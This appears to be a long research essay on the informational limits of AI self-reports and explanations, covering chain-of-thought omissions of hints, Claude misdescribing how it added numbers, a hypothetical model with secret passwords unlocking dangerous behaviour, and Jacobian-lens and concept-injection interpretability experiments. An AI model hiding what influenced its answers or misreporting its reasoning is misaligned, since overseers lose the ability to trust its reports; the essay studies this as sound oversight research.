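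Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, tested 101 people with rings of letters. Participants had to say where a particular letter had been, and how confident they were, either a quarter of a second or eight seconds after the ring vanished. Comay and colleagues adjusted the number of letters so that people were right about half the time at both delays. Participants could handle more letters at the short delay, but their confidence predicted their accuracy less well. Comay and colleagues take this as evidence against Block's view because they assume that people can judge their own accuracy better when the information is conscious.

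The dispute is about consciousness, and everyone in it accepts that a timely cue brings out information that a whole report leaves out. Phillips's objection would also matter for self-reports if asking about a state could alter it. In a transformer, later tokens can't change the activations at earlier positions, so an experimenter can save the keys and values, make a thousand copies, and ask each copy a different question about the same earlier state. The question still shapes the computation that produces the answer, so a leading question can produce a confabulated reply.

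### Choosing which errors count

A report written before the question has to leave things out, and which ones depends on how much each kind of error matters. Rate-distortion theory, which also began with Shannon, makes this precise. It starts with a penalty d(s, ŝ) for believing that the state is ŝ when it is really s. The rate-distortion function is the smallest number of bits that can keep the average penalty at or below D:

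R(D) = min I(S;Ŝ), subject to an average d(S,Ŝ) ≤ D

If yes-or-no facts are equally likely to be true or false and every error counts equally, R(D) is 1 − H₂(D) bits per fact. This is the same as the random access bound, with D as the error rate 1 − p.

The penalties make a large difference when bits are scarce. Suppose a model can use only 50 bits, about 14 tokens of prose, to report the 1,000 facts. If it spreads them evenly, the reader can answer any question with at most 63% accuracy. But ten of the facts may matter far more than the rest, such as whether the model relied on a hint or treated the request as a test. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* gives a version of the bound in which each fact can have its own accuracy. By that formula, stating the ten facts exactly takes 10 bits, and the other 40 still allow about 62% accuracy on the remaining 990. Getting all ten right therefore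 lowers the accuracy limit for everything else by only about one percentage point, so a report that gets them wrong for lack of space has allocated its bits badly.

Scarlett and Cevher similarly adapt Fano's inequality by letting whoever applies it decide which guesses count as errors. The number of possibilities, M, is then divided by the largest number of states that any one guess can cover. If a guess counts as right whenever the true state is among the thousand nearest to it, a question with a million possible answers takes about 10 bits instead of 20.

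A length limit can act as a penalty that nobody chose with care. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) examines methods that train models to reason within a token budget. These methods penalize every token equally, which the paper calls a "flat tax", and so encourage models to cut essential steps along with filler. The paper recommends treating short reasoning as lossy compression, in which a step is worth keeping if it helps to predict the answer. That suits a model trained to answer correctly, but it may not suit a self-report. A model's use of a forbidden source could be useless for predicting the answer and still be what the reader most needs to know. Which penalties a model's reports reflect depends on what its training rewarded.

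### Misleading by omission

Honesty covers what a report leads the reader to believe as well as what it asserts, so limited capacity can make a report misleading even if every sentence in it is true. The report has to leave things out, and readers draw conclusions from what is missing. If a model lists four reasons for an answer, most readers will assume that no fifth reason outweighed them. If that assumption is false, a one-bit answer would correct it, but the reader has to know what to ask, and the omitted fact may be the only thing that would have prompted the question.

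Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, studied omissions like this in chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before their answers. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to an option the model had not originally chosen. When a model switched to the hinted option, its chain of thought didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of this reasoning, which other researchers call unfaithful, is only incomplete, because turning a computation spread across the network into a linear story requires lossy compression.

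To test this, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 responses for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or was marked by black squares beside the suggested option, extra responses made little difference.

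This is weak evidence that the models ran out of room. Generating more responses doesn't make any of them longer, and a reader normally sees only one. Mentioning the professor would take about a dozen tokens. Zaman and Srivastava decided against raising the length limit because models may stop early anyway, which suggests that the limit wasn't what kept the hint out. They suspect that models treat a person's recommendation, but not metadata, as worth acknowledging. If so, the models omitted the hint because of how they select what to mention. Whether this was also dishonest depends on what the model represented about the hint's influence and what readers concluded from the omission, and the experiment didn't measure either.

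A report with limited capacity cannot mention everything, but it almost always has room for any one important thing. Readers can therefore keep a list of questions that the model must answer in every report. The answers to ten yes-or-no questions take at most 10 bits, and they cover the omissions that somebody thought of in advance. A general disclaimer such as "this account leaves things out" is no substitute for these answers. If it appears in every report, it carries zero bits, because the reader would see it whatever the model's state.

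To find omissions that nobody anticipated, a reader can ask questions at random, as in Sperling's exam. If a model would answer 10% of all possible questions falsely, 20 random questions have an 88% chance of exposing at least one false answer, provided the reader can check the answers independently. Random questions are much less likely to find a single important fact. If only one fact in a thousand matters, 20 questions have a 2% chance of covering it.

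The limit also means that a gap in a report is not a useful sign of dishonesty, though it would be if complete reports were feasible. Every report has to leave out nearly everything, so an honest summary and an attempt to hide one fact can be identical. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a measurement of the activations or the answer to a direct question about the missing fact. To keep hiding the fact, the model would have to evade the question or lie.

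## Why a short explanation cannot describe a whole model

When a model truthfully says it relied on a hint, it explains one answer. Its user may also want to know how it would respond to other prompts, including ones nobody has tried. A complete explanation would describe the model's whole behavior, which is the probability it assigns to every possible output for every possible prompt.

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object, such as one fixed model, as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Shannon's entropy instead measures information over a range of possibilities. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the string 01 repeated a million times, which a one-line loop can print. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no such short program, because there are far fewer short programs than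 possible records. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. For a language model, one such limit is the size of its code and weights. At 8 bits each, the weights of a small model with 7 billion parameters take up 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading English without a break would read about 4 billion bits a year, so 56 billion bits would take about 14 years. The model's true complexity may be far lower, but nobody knows by how much.

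### Explanations that may contain errors

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model. An explanation that matches the model on every input can't have lower complexity than the model, because any program that computes the explanation also computes the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about at least one input.

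One wrong input among billions may not matter, so Rao also considers explanations with an error of at most δ:

κ(δ) ≥ R(δ) − c

Here κ(δ) is the length of the shortest such explanation, c is a constant, and R(δ) is the rate-distortion function, the fewest bits that can represent the model with that much error. The proof is short because κ(δ) and R(δ) have nearly the same definition. The bound is more informative when the reader knows the range of possible models, because one can then calculate R(δ).

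Suppose a model answers yes or no to each of 2²⁰ (about a million) questions, and its answers are as patternless as coin tosses. The formula for independent facts implies that an explanation needs about 748,000 bits to predict 95% of the answers, and still needs about 198,000 bits to predict 75%.

These figures contradict one of Rao's theorems, which says that for nearly all such functions, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong at least a quarter of the time. An explanation that listed three-quarters of the answers and guessed the rest would be wrong only about an eighth of the time. Rao's proof multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that any one of them does well, and it needs that product to be small, which is true only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. With that correction, the argument still shows that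 patternless behavior has no short, accurate explanation. Language models are far from patternless, though, since they can answer questions they have never seen.

### Performance, faithfulness and length

Suzuki and Wang prove that an AI system and its explanation can't meet four conditions together:

- The environment is complex, meaning that no short program can work out the correct outputs from the inputs.
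- The system performs well, giving correct outputs a high probability.
- The explanation is interpretable, which requires it to be short.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed interpreter program can use it to compute the probability of any output as precisely as anyone likes.

In simplified form, their inequality is:

E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ(X)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] − small terms

X is a prompt, Y is the correct output, and E is the average over both. Q(Y|X) is the probability the model gives Y, and ℓ(X) is the length in bits of a faithful explanation of the model's behavior on X. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. The first term is the expected log perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts. It is zero if the model always gives the correct output a probability of 1, and 10 bits if that probability is always 1/1,024.

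The inequality holds because anyone with a faithful explanation can turn it into a program that produces Y. The explanation gives each possible output a probability, so the outputs can be laid end to end along a line of length 1, each occupying a stretch as long as its probability. Any point within Y's stretch identifies Y, and specifying such a point takes about −log₂ Q(Y|X) bits, since a longer stretch needs fewer digits. The explanation, these digits and some fixed decoding software together make up a program that produces Y from X, and no such program can be shorter than C(Y|X).

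Suppose a model has memorized a phone directory whose ten-digit numbers follow no pattern. Each number contains about 33 bits that nobody could work out from the name. If the model is nearly certain of the correct number, its log perplexity is close to zero, so a faithful explanation has to supply those 33 bits. A model that guesses at random has a log perplexity of about 33 bits per number, and a single line can explain it.

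The theorem never requires the explanation of a single response to be much longer than the response, because a program can always produce the response by containing a copy of it. Explanations become unmanageably long only when one explanation has to cover many prompts. If a list of a million names counts as one prompt, the same inequality requires a faithful explanation of the model's directory to be about 33 million bits long.

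Ordinary unpredictability doesn't lengthen the explanation either. When a story could continue in many equally good ways, C(Y|X) is high, but so is the log perplexity of even the best model, and the two largely cancel. Suzuki and Wang show that the inequality implies nothing about the explanation's length if entropy replaces complexity. In their example of an environment where complexity matters, the only correct output is a long string with no pattern. An explanation becomes long when it has to convey knowledge that the model has and the prompt doesn't supply.

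Nobody can compute how much of this knowledge the real environment requires. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that the amount is large, and point out that text generation worked poorly until large models arrived. Their hypothesis is plausible because a general-purpose assistant has to know many facts that don't follow from one another.

### How far the theorems reach

Both papers use length as a proxy for intelligibility. Suzuki and Wang assume only that nobody can understand an extremely long explanation. They consider the objection that a long but regular text might be easy to understand, and reply that such a text would have a short equivalent. But people easily use a phone directory, which is long and patternless, because they look up one name at a time. "It recalls numbers from a memorized list" is also a good explanation of how a model that has memorized a directory works, though it doesn't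 let anyone predict a single number.

A short explanation can be complete but useless, like a report that only repeats the prompt. In principle, someone with the training data could reconstruct a model exactly from its training code and random seed, but they would have to run the training and then the model to find out what it does. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their measure ignores computing time.

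How much an explanation conveys also depends on what the reader already knows. The small terms in the inequality include the length of the interpreter program, counted three times. That length is negligible for a simple interpreter, but human readers bring a lot of knowledge. Anyone with an atlas can use "It names capital cities correctly" to predict about 200 answers. An interpreter that already contained the model's weights would need no explanation. The inequality would still hold, but only because the interpreter's length would add billions of bits to the usually small terms.

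Finally, a completely faithful explanation must cover every prompt and every possible output, but most questions concern only a few. Rao shows that an explanation can be very short if it covers only inputs so close together that the model's output hardly changes, since one number then describes the output for all of them. Rao claims that the length grows only logarithmically with the size of the neighborhood, but that calculation omits the separate values the explanation would need for each part of the neighborhood. Rao's argument for limiting explanations to inputs that actually occur is stronger. For smooth functions, the upper bound on explanation length grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, so if data with 1,000 coordinates vary in only 10 dimensions, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

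### What regulators can still ask for

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Rao argues in the proof that the error of a readable explanation becomes significant as models grow more complex, but the bound used there doesn't grow with complexity. It applies to the largest error on any input, so a single mistake is enough to satisfy it.

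A model can be very complex and still have a short explanation that is almost always right. Suppose its inputs are strings of 100 bits, and it answers "no" to all of them except a million chosen at random. Listing the exceptions takes about 80 million bits, yet the explanation "it always says no" is wrong only about once in 10²⁴ inputs if all inputs are equally likely. But that explanation would omit something important if the exceptions were passwords that unlocked dangerous behavior. It should then mention that such passwords exist, which takes one more sentence and doesn't require listing them.

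Suzuki and Wang's theorem supports the conclusion that readable explanations of capable models will be incomplete. Their advice to governments and industry goes further, telling them to assume that explanations "will continue to be unfaithful". But an incomplete explanation need not contain anything false. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation "the applicant's address affected the decision" may be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

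A law would be unworkable if it required a short text from which anyone could predict everything a model would do, but it is less clear that any existing law does. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory because it calls for accurate high-risk systems whose output users can interpret. However, Article 13 requires "sufficient" transparency, which is a much weaker standard than zero error. Both papers favor partial explanations chosen for a purpose, and regulators can require those explanations to be true.

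### Programs that contain their own description

Some people suspect a deeper obstacle, that no system can contain a full description of itself. The description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. This reasoning is wrong for fixed code, as an instruction in English can show:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

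Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. It avoids an infinite regress by using the same words twice, once as a command and once as the text to copy. Programs that print their own source code work the same way. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem to prove that any system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself. Self-reference therefore doesn't rule out a language model reciting its own weights, though the proof doesn't show that a trained model can do so. Svozil adds that no general method can work out such a description from a system's behavior.

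Having a description of itself also doesn't let a system predict everything it will do. Suppose a model must answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Either answer is false, however much the model knows about itself. The physicist David Wolpert used the same kind of question to prove that no device can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about a universe that contains it. Limited bandwidth doesn't cause the paradox, since the answer is a single bit. A model that is free to choose its words can honestly reply that neither answer would be true.

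### Reporting on a state that keeps changing

A system's code can stay fixed while the system describes it, but its state changes. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or not. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, explains that the observer can't register every difference in the whole system because it is only a part of it. If a 10-bit system includes a 2-bit observer, the system has 1,024 possible states but the observer has only four.

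The observer can still be right about particular things, since two bits are enough to record the answers to any two yes-or-no questions about the other eight. Breuer's theorem also concerns present states, while a self-report usually describes an earlier one. Svozil notes that measuring a state can disturb it, but that in classical physics the disturbance can be as small as one likes. A transformer avoids the disturbance entirely, because attention reads the stored keys and values without altering them.

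The counting argument also assumes that the whole system has more possible states than the observer. However, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, given unlimited precision, any two different states that an unmodified transformer can reach by reading text produce different final vectors. Concept injection creates states that no text produces, so the theorem does not apply to them.

A subtler problem is whether an observer can confirm that its self-observation is accurate. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* argues that asking a perfect outside observer wouldn't provide that confirmation, because the first observer would have to use its own powers of observation to receive the answer. A model has the same difficulty confirming its own reports, but people who can compare those reports with its activations don't need the model's confirmation.

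Writing a report also adds to the state, because the model computes far more activations for each new token than that token can describe. If a model began writing out all its activations, including those computed while writing, the number left to report would grow with every token, although a reader with the weights could still recompute the activations from the text.

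## Which internal representations a model can put into words

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, correctly adds 36 and 59. They found several routes running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5, and the two results together gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

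The model probably gave a false account of its method because the parallel routes shaped the answer without becoming part of Z, the portion of the state that the model can put into words. It wasn't necessarily lying, because it may have had no representation of its own method to compare with the textbook one. A length limit can't explain the mistake, because "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" is no longer than the false account.

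Other computations do seem to reach Z. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* that when the same model had to multiply 5 by the square root of 0.64 and round down, the steps it reported matched the ones it had computed. To find out which computations reach Z, researchers need a way to identify Z that doesn't rely on the model's own account.

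### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method called the Jacobian lens. For any vector in the residual stream, the lens lists the words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later, in an average context.

A change to the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and token position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the effect, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe the relationship. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final-layer vector changes as one number in the earlier vector changes.

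A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general tendency to make the model say a word with the concept's particular job in that prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the idea of a spider makes the model more likely to say "8". Averaging over many contexts washes out the link to "8" and keeps the link to "spider". The Anthropic team averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

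J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

E is the average over passages, starting positions t, and every position t′ from t onward. To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final operations:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the fixed matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling applied just before it. One matrix therefore replaces all the layers after ℓ. The result is a ranked list of tokens. In the question about webs, "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

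An older tool, the logit lens, applies W_U directly, as if a vector meant the same thing at every layer. Its results match the Jacobian lens's in the last layers but are mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, which makes it worse at showing intermediate steps. On a prompt with Mars as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens showed "red" from the early middle layers onward, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

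The lens gives each token a direction at each layer, which is the token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough combination of token directions could reproduce any vector, including one that has nothing to do with words. The definition of J-space therefore allows only a few directions at a time:

h_ℓ = Σ cᵢvᵢ + r

A vector lies in J-space if it exactly equals a weighted sum of token directions, Σ cᵢvᵢ, in which no weight cᵢ is negative and at most k weights (usually 25 or fewer) are above zero. For any other vector, the closest such sum is its J-space component, and r is the remainder.

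In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the lens produced mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, it showed abstract content that persisted from one token to the next. After that, it mostly showed the token the model was about to write. It is unclear whether the early layers contain nothing reportable or whether the lens can't read them.

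### How much J-space holds

To estimate how many token directions are active at once, the team reconstructed activations from increasing numbers of them, stopping when adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. The median count was about 25 in the middle layers. After subtracting the variance explained by the same number of random directions, the token directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

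Twenty-five active tokens represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model read the word "shark", the tokens "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean" were also active. The researchers therefore gave it lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which list words ranked in the lens's top 25 at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were in the top 25, however long the list grew. At a single layer, only one or two were.

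When all the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared in the lens within the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. The model had apparently represented the category, which the lens can only display as its members. The old words disappeared quickly when the category changed. For example, after eight animals, a single color displaced most of the animal words.

These limits apply to what is active at one position. The stored keys and values still hold what the model computed at earlier positions, so the model may be able to report a word later even after it has dropped out of J-space.

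Holding a concept in mind and doing arithmetic seem to compete for limited capacity. When the team had the model copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and farm animals, both topics often appeared at the same token. When the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the fruits and the arithmetic almost never appeared at the same token. The answer to the arithmetic problem still reached the top five at some point in 72% of responses, compared with 95% when the model had only that problem to solve.

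*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited from outside researchers, gives reasons why the figure of 25 could be too high or too low. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who study consciousness, compare it with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory and suspect that overlapping tokens inflate it. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long worry that it is too low because the lens misses concepts that have no token, and the same measurement could contain both errors.

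These figures are not in bits. Specifying which 25 tokens are active in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most about 330 bits, less than half of what a 200-token report carries at 3.7 bits per token. Reporting each token's strength would take more bits, though the tendency of related words to appear together would reduce the total. A model could easily list 25 words, but it would need a far longer report to list them for every position in a long prompt.

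The 10% figure is even less useful for estimating bits. In a random number from 0000 to 9999, the first digit accounts for 99% of the variance and the last for about a millionth, but each carries 3.3 bits. A small share of the variance can therefore contain a large share of the information, and it can also have most of the influence on what the model says.

Some information may disappear before it reaches a form that the model can report. In one experiment, researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they were close to those for one country or the other, and they switched sharply between the two as the proportions changed. A report based on these later layers could name a country, but it probably couldn't give the proportions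 of the blend, such as 60% one country and 40% the other.

### Swapping one concept for another

The team began with concept vectors obtained without the lens, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the output and testing them for that same effect would prove little. For each concept, they recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, built from 16 token directions, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

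The researchers tested simple reports, such as having the model think of a sport and name it. If it was about to say "soccer", they replaced soccer with rugby in its activations, using either the J-space components or the remainders, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders.

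Even that 5% seems to have depended on J-space, because a later layer could detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into J-space. When the team prevented this by holding the relevant token directions at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to zero. For these one-word answers, J-space appears to have been the only route from the model's internal state to its report, as the data processing inequality requires of Z.

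The comparison still depends on the lens, which split each vector and put the part most closely tied to saying the word on one side. Reasoning is a fairer test because the lens's construction doesn't guarantee that unspoken steps will use the same directions. In the question about webs, replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions of this type, swapping the J-space components of the unspoken step made the matching answer the model's first choice 61% of the time. Swapping the remainders did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering J-space.

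Planning showed the same dependence. The model was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "night", and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the team replaced "fight" with "light" in J-space before the model wrote the second line, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The edit also changed "coming", so the planned word had influenced the words leading up to it.

Replacing one country with another changed the answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents in 42 of 48 trials, but replacing one number with another worked in none of 48. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. Yet when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. A model might therefore be able to report that it reached 21 but not how it added 4 and 17, which would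 fit Haiku's mistake about 36 + 59.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He reports that the core claims replicated, although swaps had only a weak positive effect on verbal reports. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so editing the unspoken step ("France") may work only because it also partly edits the answer ("Paris"). In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which counts against that explanation. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed on Qwen, perhaps because the model is weaker or the setup had errors.

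A report also depends on attention heads that bring J-space content forward from earlier positions. The Anthropic team disabled the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied token directions most strongly and faithfully. This changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. But when the researchers planted concepts in the model's activations, it reported them on 9% of trials instead of 54%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce these reports.

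### Information the model uses without naming it

While the model worked on a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when it had to name a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

An experiment on line breaks gave a similar result. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters fit. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and swapping number tokens didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, the lens showed numbers at twenty positions in the prompt. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

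J-space seems to limit what a model can name and reason about, but it doesn't limit everything that the model's text reveals about its state. For example, anyone can learn the line width the model was tracking by counting the characters in its lines, even if the model never mentions the width. A reader who studies how a report is written may also learn things that the report doesn't state.

The contents of J-space also depend on the question. The team gave the model the same passage after either an instruction to predict the next word, which required a suitable tense, or a question about when the events took place. The token "past" appeared in J-space only with the question about time, though the model's next-word predictions also used the right tense. Knowing the question in advance can thus affect which information becomes reportable, as well as how many bits the answer takes. If the question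 comes after the passage, the model has to answer from what it has already stored.

A concept can be in J-space even if the rest of the model represents something different. When the model had to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" became active in J-space. A probe that ignored J-space showed almost no change in how the model represented the code. A report drawn from J-space could therefore be false unless the model also keeps track of which contents it is only imagining.

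In a broader test, the researchers deleted the ten most active token directions at every position across a range of layers. They spared the directions for tokens the model was likely to output next, so that the deletion would disrupt its internal reasoning and not just its choice of words. The table shows how Sonnet 4.5 did on fourteen tasks at the heaviest of three deletion settings. Math problems count as two tasks because the model solved them with and without written reasoning.

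| Effect of the deletion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice exam questions; finding the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage; classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable |
| Score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher; completing analogies; summarizing; trivia questions; multi-step factual questions; translation; writing sonnets |
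| Much smaller loss with written reasoning than without it | Math word problems |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that classification, comparison and simple recall can run automatically, while tasks that involve inferring something and then building on it need J-space. Trivia questions fit this division poorly, since they also test recall. They may have been harder than the exam questions because the model had to produce the answer instead of recognizing it among several options. The paper acknowledges that there is no way yet to predict which other tasks need J-space. It also proposes that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't need J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need it true by definition.

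If a model can still classify a review as negative after losing its most active verbalizable content, its explanation of the classification may be based on something that played no part in the decision. Finding out whether the model used "disappointed" requires an intervention, because the lens can show only that it was active while the model read the review.

Deleting J-space content also changed how models described their own experience. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its processing, but in a flatter and more mechanical style. Its descriptions of an imagined person opening a long-awaited letter lost their experiential language too, so J-space may be necessary for writing vividly about anyone's experience. The change in style therefore does not establish that the model's usual descriptions of itself are based on something it detects internally.

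### Learning to report from examples

J-space consists of directions for which the model already has a word. Ji-An and colleagues used the sentence-labeling task that Singh and colleagues later criticized to test whether models could learn to report on other directions. The sentences described moral or immoral behavior, and in each test the labels were based on a different direction in the model's activations.

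The direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences had a clear meaning. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and most had no obvious interpretation.

Llama-3.1-8B's reports became more accurate as it saw more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and reported it best, and it reported principal components with higher variance more accurately than those with lower variance. Its accuracy was well below that of an ideal observer, a theoretical upper bound on performance. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report only a "metacognitively reportable space" with far fewer dimensions than the full activations.

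The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. A model could fall short of the ideal observer because it can't access the activations, or because it can't work out from the examples which direction the labels follow. The researchers also tested only a selection of principal components, so they didn't directly measure the size of the reportable space. Singh and colleagues' objection that a model can sometimes infer the labels from the text alone also still applies.

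The advantage of high-variance directions in the labeling task is compatible with the evidence that a small share of the variance controls verbal reports, because the two studies tested different abilities. In the labeling task, the model had to discover an unfamiliar distinction from examples, which is easier if the sentences differ strongly along it, whereas in the swap experiments it only had to name a familiar concept. Neither result implies that a model can describe a high-variance direction in ordinary language without examples to learn from.

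### A workspace or a set of representations

Anthropic's team calls J-space a "global workspace", after a theory of human consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to the theory, many specialized processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of these processes can use it, and this shared access makes the information conscious.

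Dehaene and Naccache consider the discovery a landmark, though they list several differences from the brain. For example, the human workspace sustains its contents through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Anthropic afterward added more analyses, including the experiment with blended country names. Dehaene and Naccache accept that experiment as evidence of an all-or-none transition, but they still say the capacity limit may differ from the human one.

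Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that a model has some representations it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The third is that this stream connects specialized modules in the way the theory describes. Butlin et al. find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. They also point out that a method that looks for directions with large effects on future words will tend to find directions with wide influence inside the network, whether or not those directions belong to one system.

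The weakest claim is enough to imply a limit on self-reports. If the pathways Haiku used to add 36 and 59 never reached a reportable form, its account of them would be unreliable whether or not it has a unified workspace. The stronger claims matter more for predicting where else such gaps will occur. If reportable content passes through one shared system, a model that can report a concept in one setting should usually be able to report it in another, but if it depends on many independent mechanisms, researchers would have to test each kind of report separately.

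### Concepts that no single token names

The Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that match a single token. It detected "blackmail" as the fragment "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". It also produces an unordered list, so it could list "spider", "legs" and "eight" as active without showing how the model relates them. A self-report has to include those relations, because "I chose the answer despite the hint" and "I chose the answer because of the hint" involve nearly the same concepts.

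The team tried two extensions. The template lens has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens, derived from passages that lead up to the word. It found unspoken steps about equally well whether their names were one token long or four, while the original lens did much worse on the longer names. The oracle lens uses a model trained to propose short phrases whose directions together approximate an activation. In Haiku 4.5, ten phrases of four tokens each could produce readings such as "this dosage be toxic".

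The phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that evens out the variance across directions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the original 10%, but it suggests that the measured size of the reportable part depends on the instrument's vocabulary. The oracle lens also requires additional trained models, which could introduce errors.

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, also looked beyond single English words by studying Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" became active after ambiguous sentences, such as lines that might belong to a poem. Suppressing them made the model less likely to notice puns and continue rhymes. These results are preliminary, and the tokens might only reflect confusion. But if an English-language model represented the same question, a lens limited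 to single English tokens could miss it.

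## What models report when a concept is planted in their activations

Concept injection makes it possible to measure how much information a self-report carries about a model's activations, because the text doesn't determine which concept was planted. If an experimenter picks one of nine concepts at random, the choice contains about 3.17 bits. The mutual information between the planted concept and the model's answer measures how many of those bits reach the answer, and they must have come through the activations.

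A simpler question is whether the experimenter injected anything. If half the trials have an injection, a yes-or-no answer that is always correct carries 1 bit.

### Lindsey's experiments with Claude

Lindsey tested Claude models with vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, obtained from "Tell me about" prompts as in the J-space experiments. In a separate prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.

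A response counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The required order keeps the model from inferring the injection from its own text.

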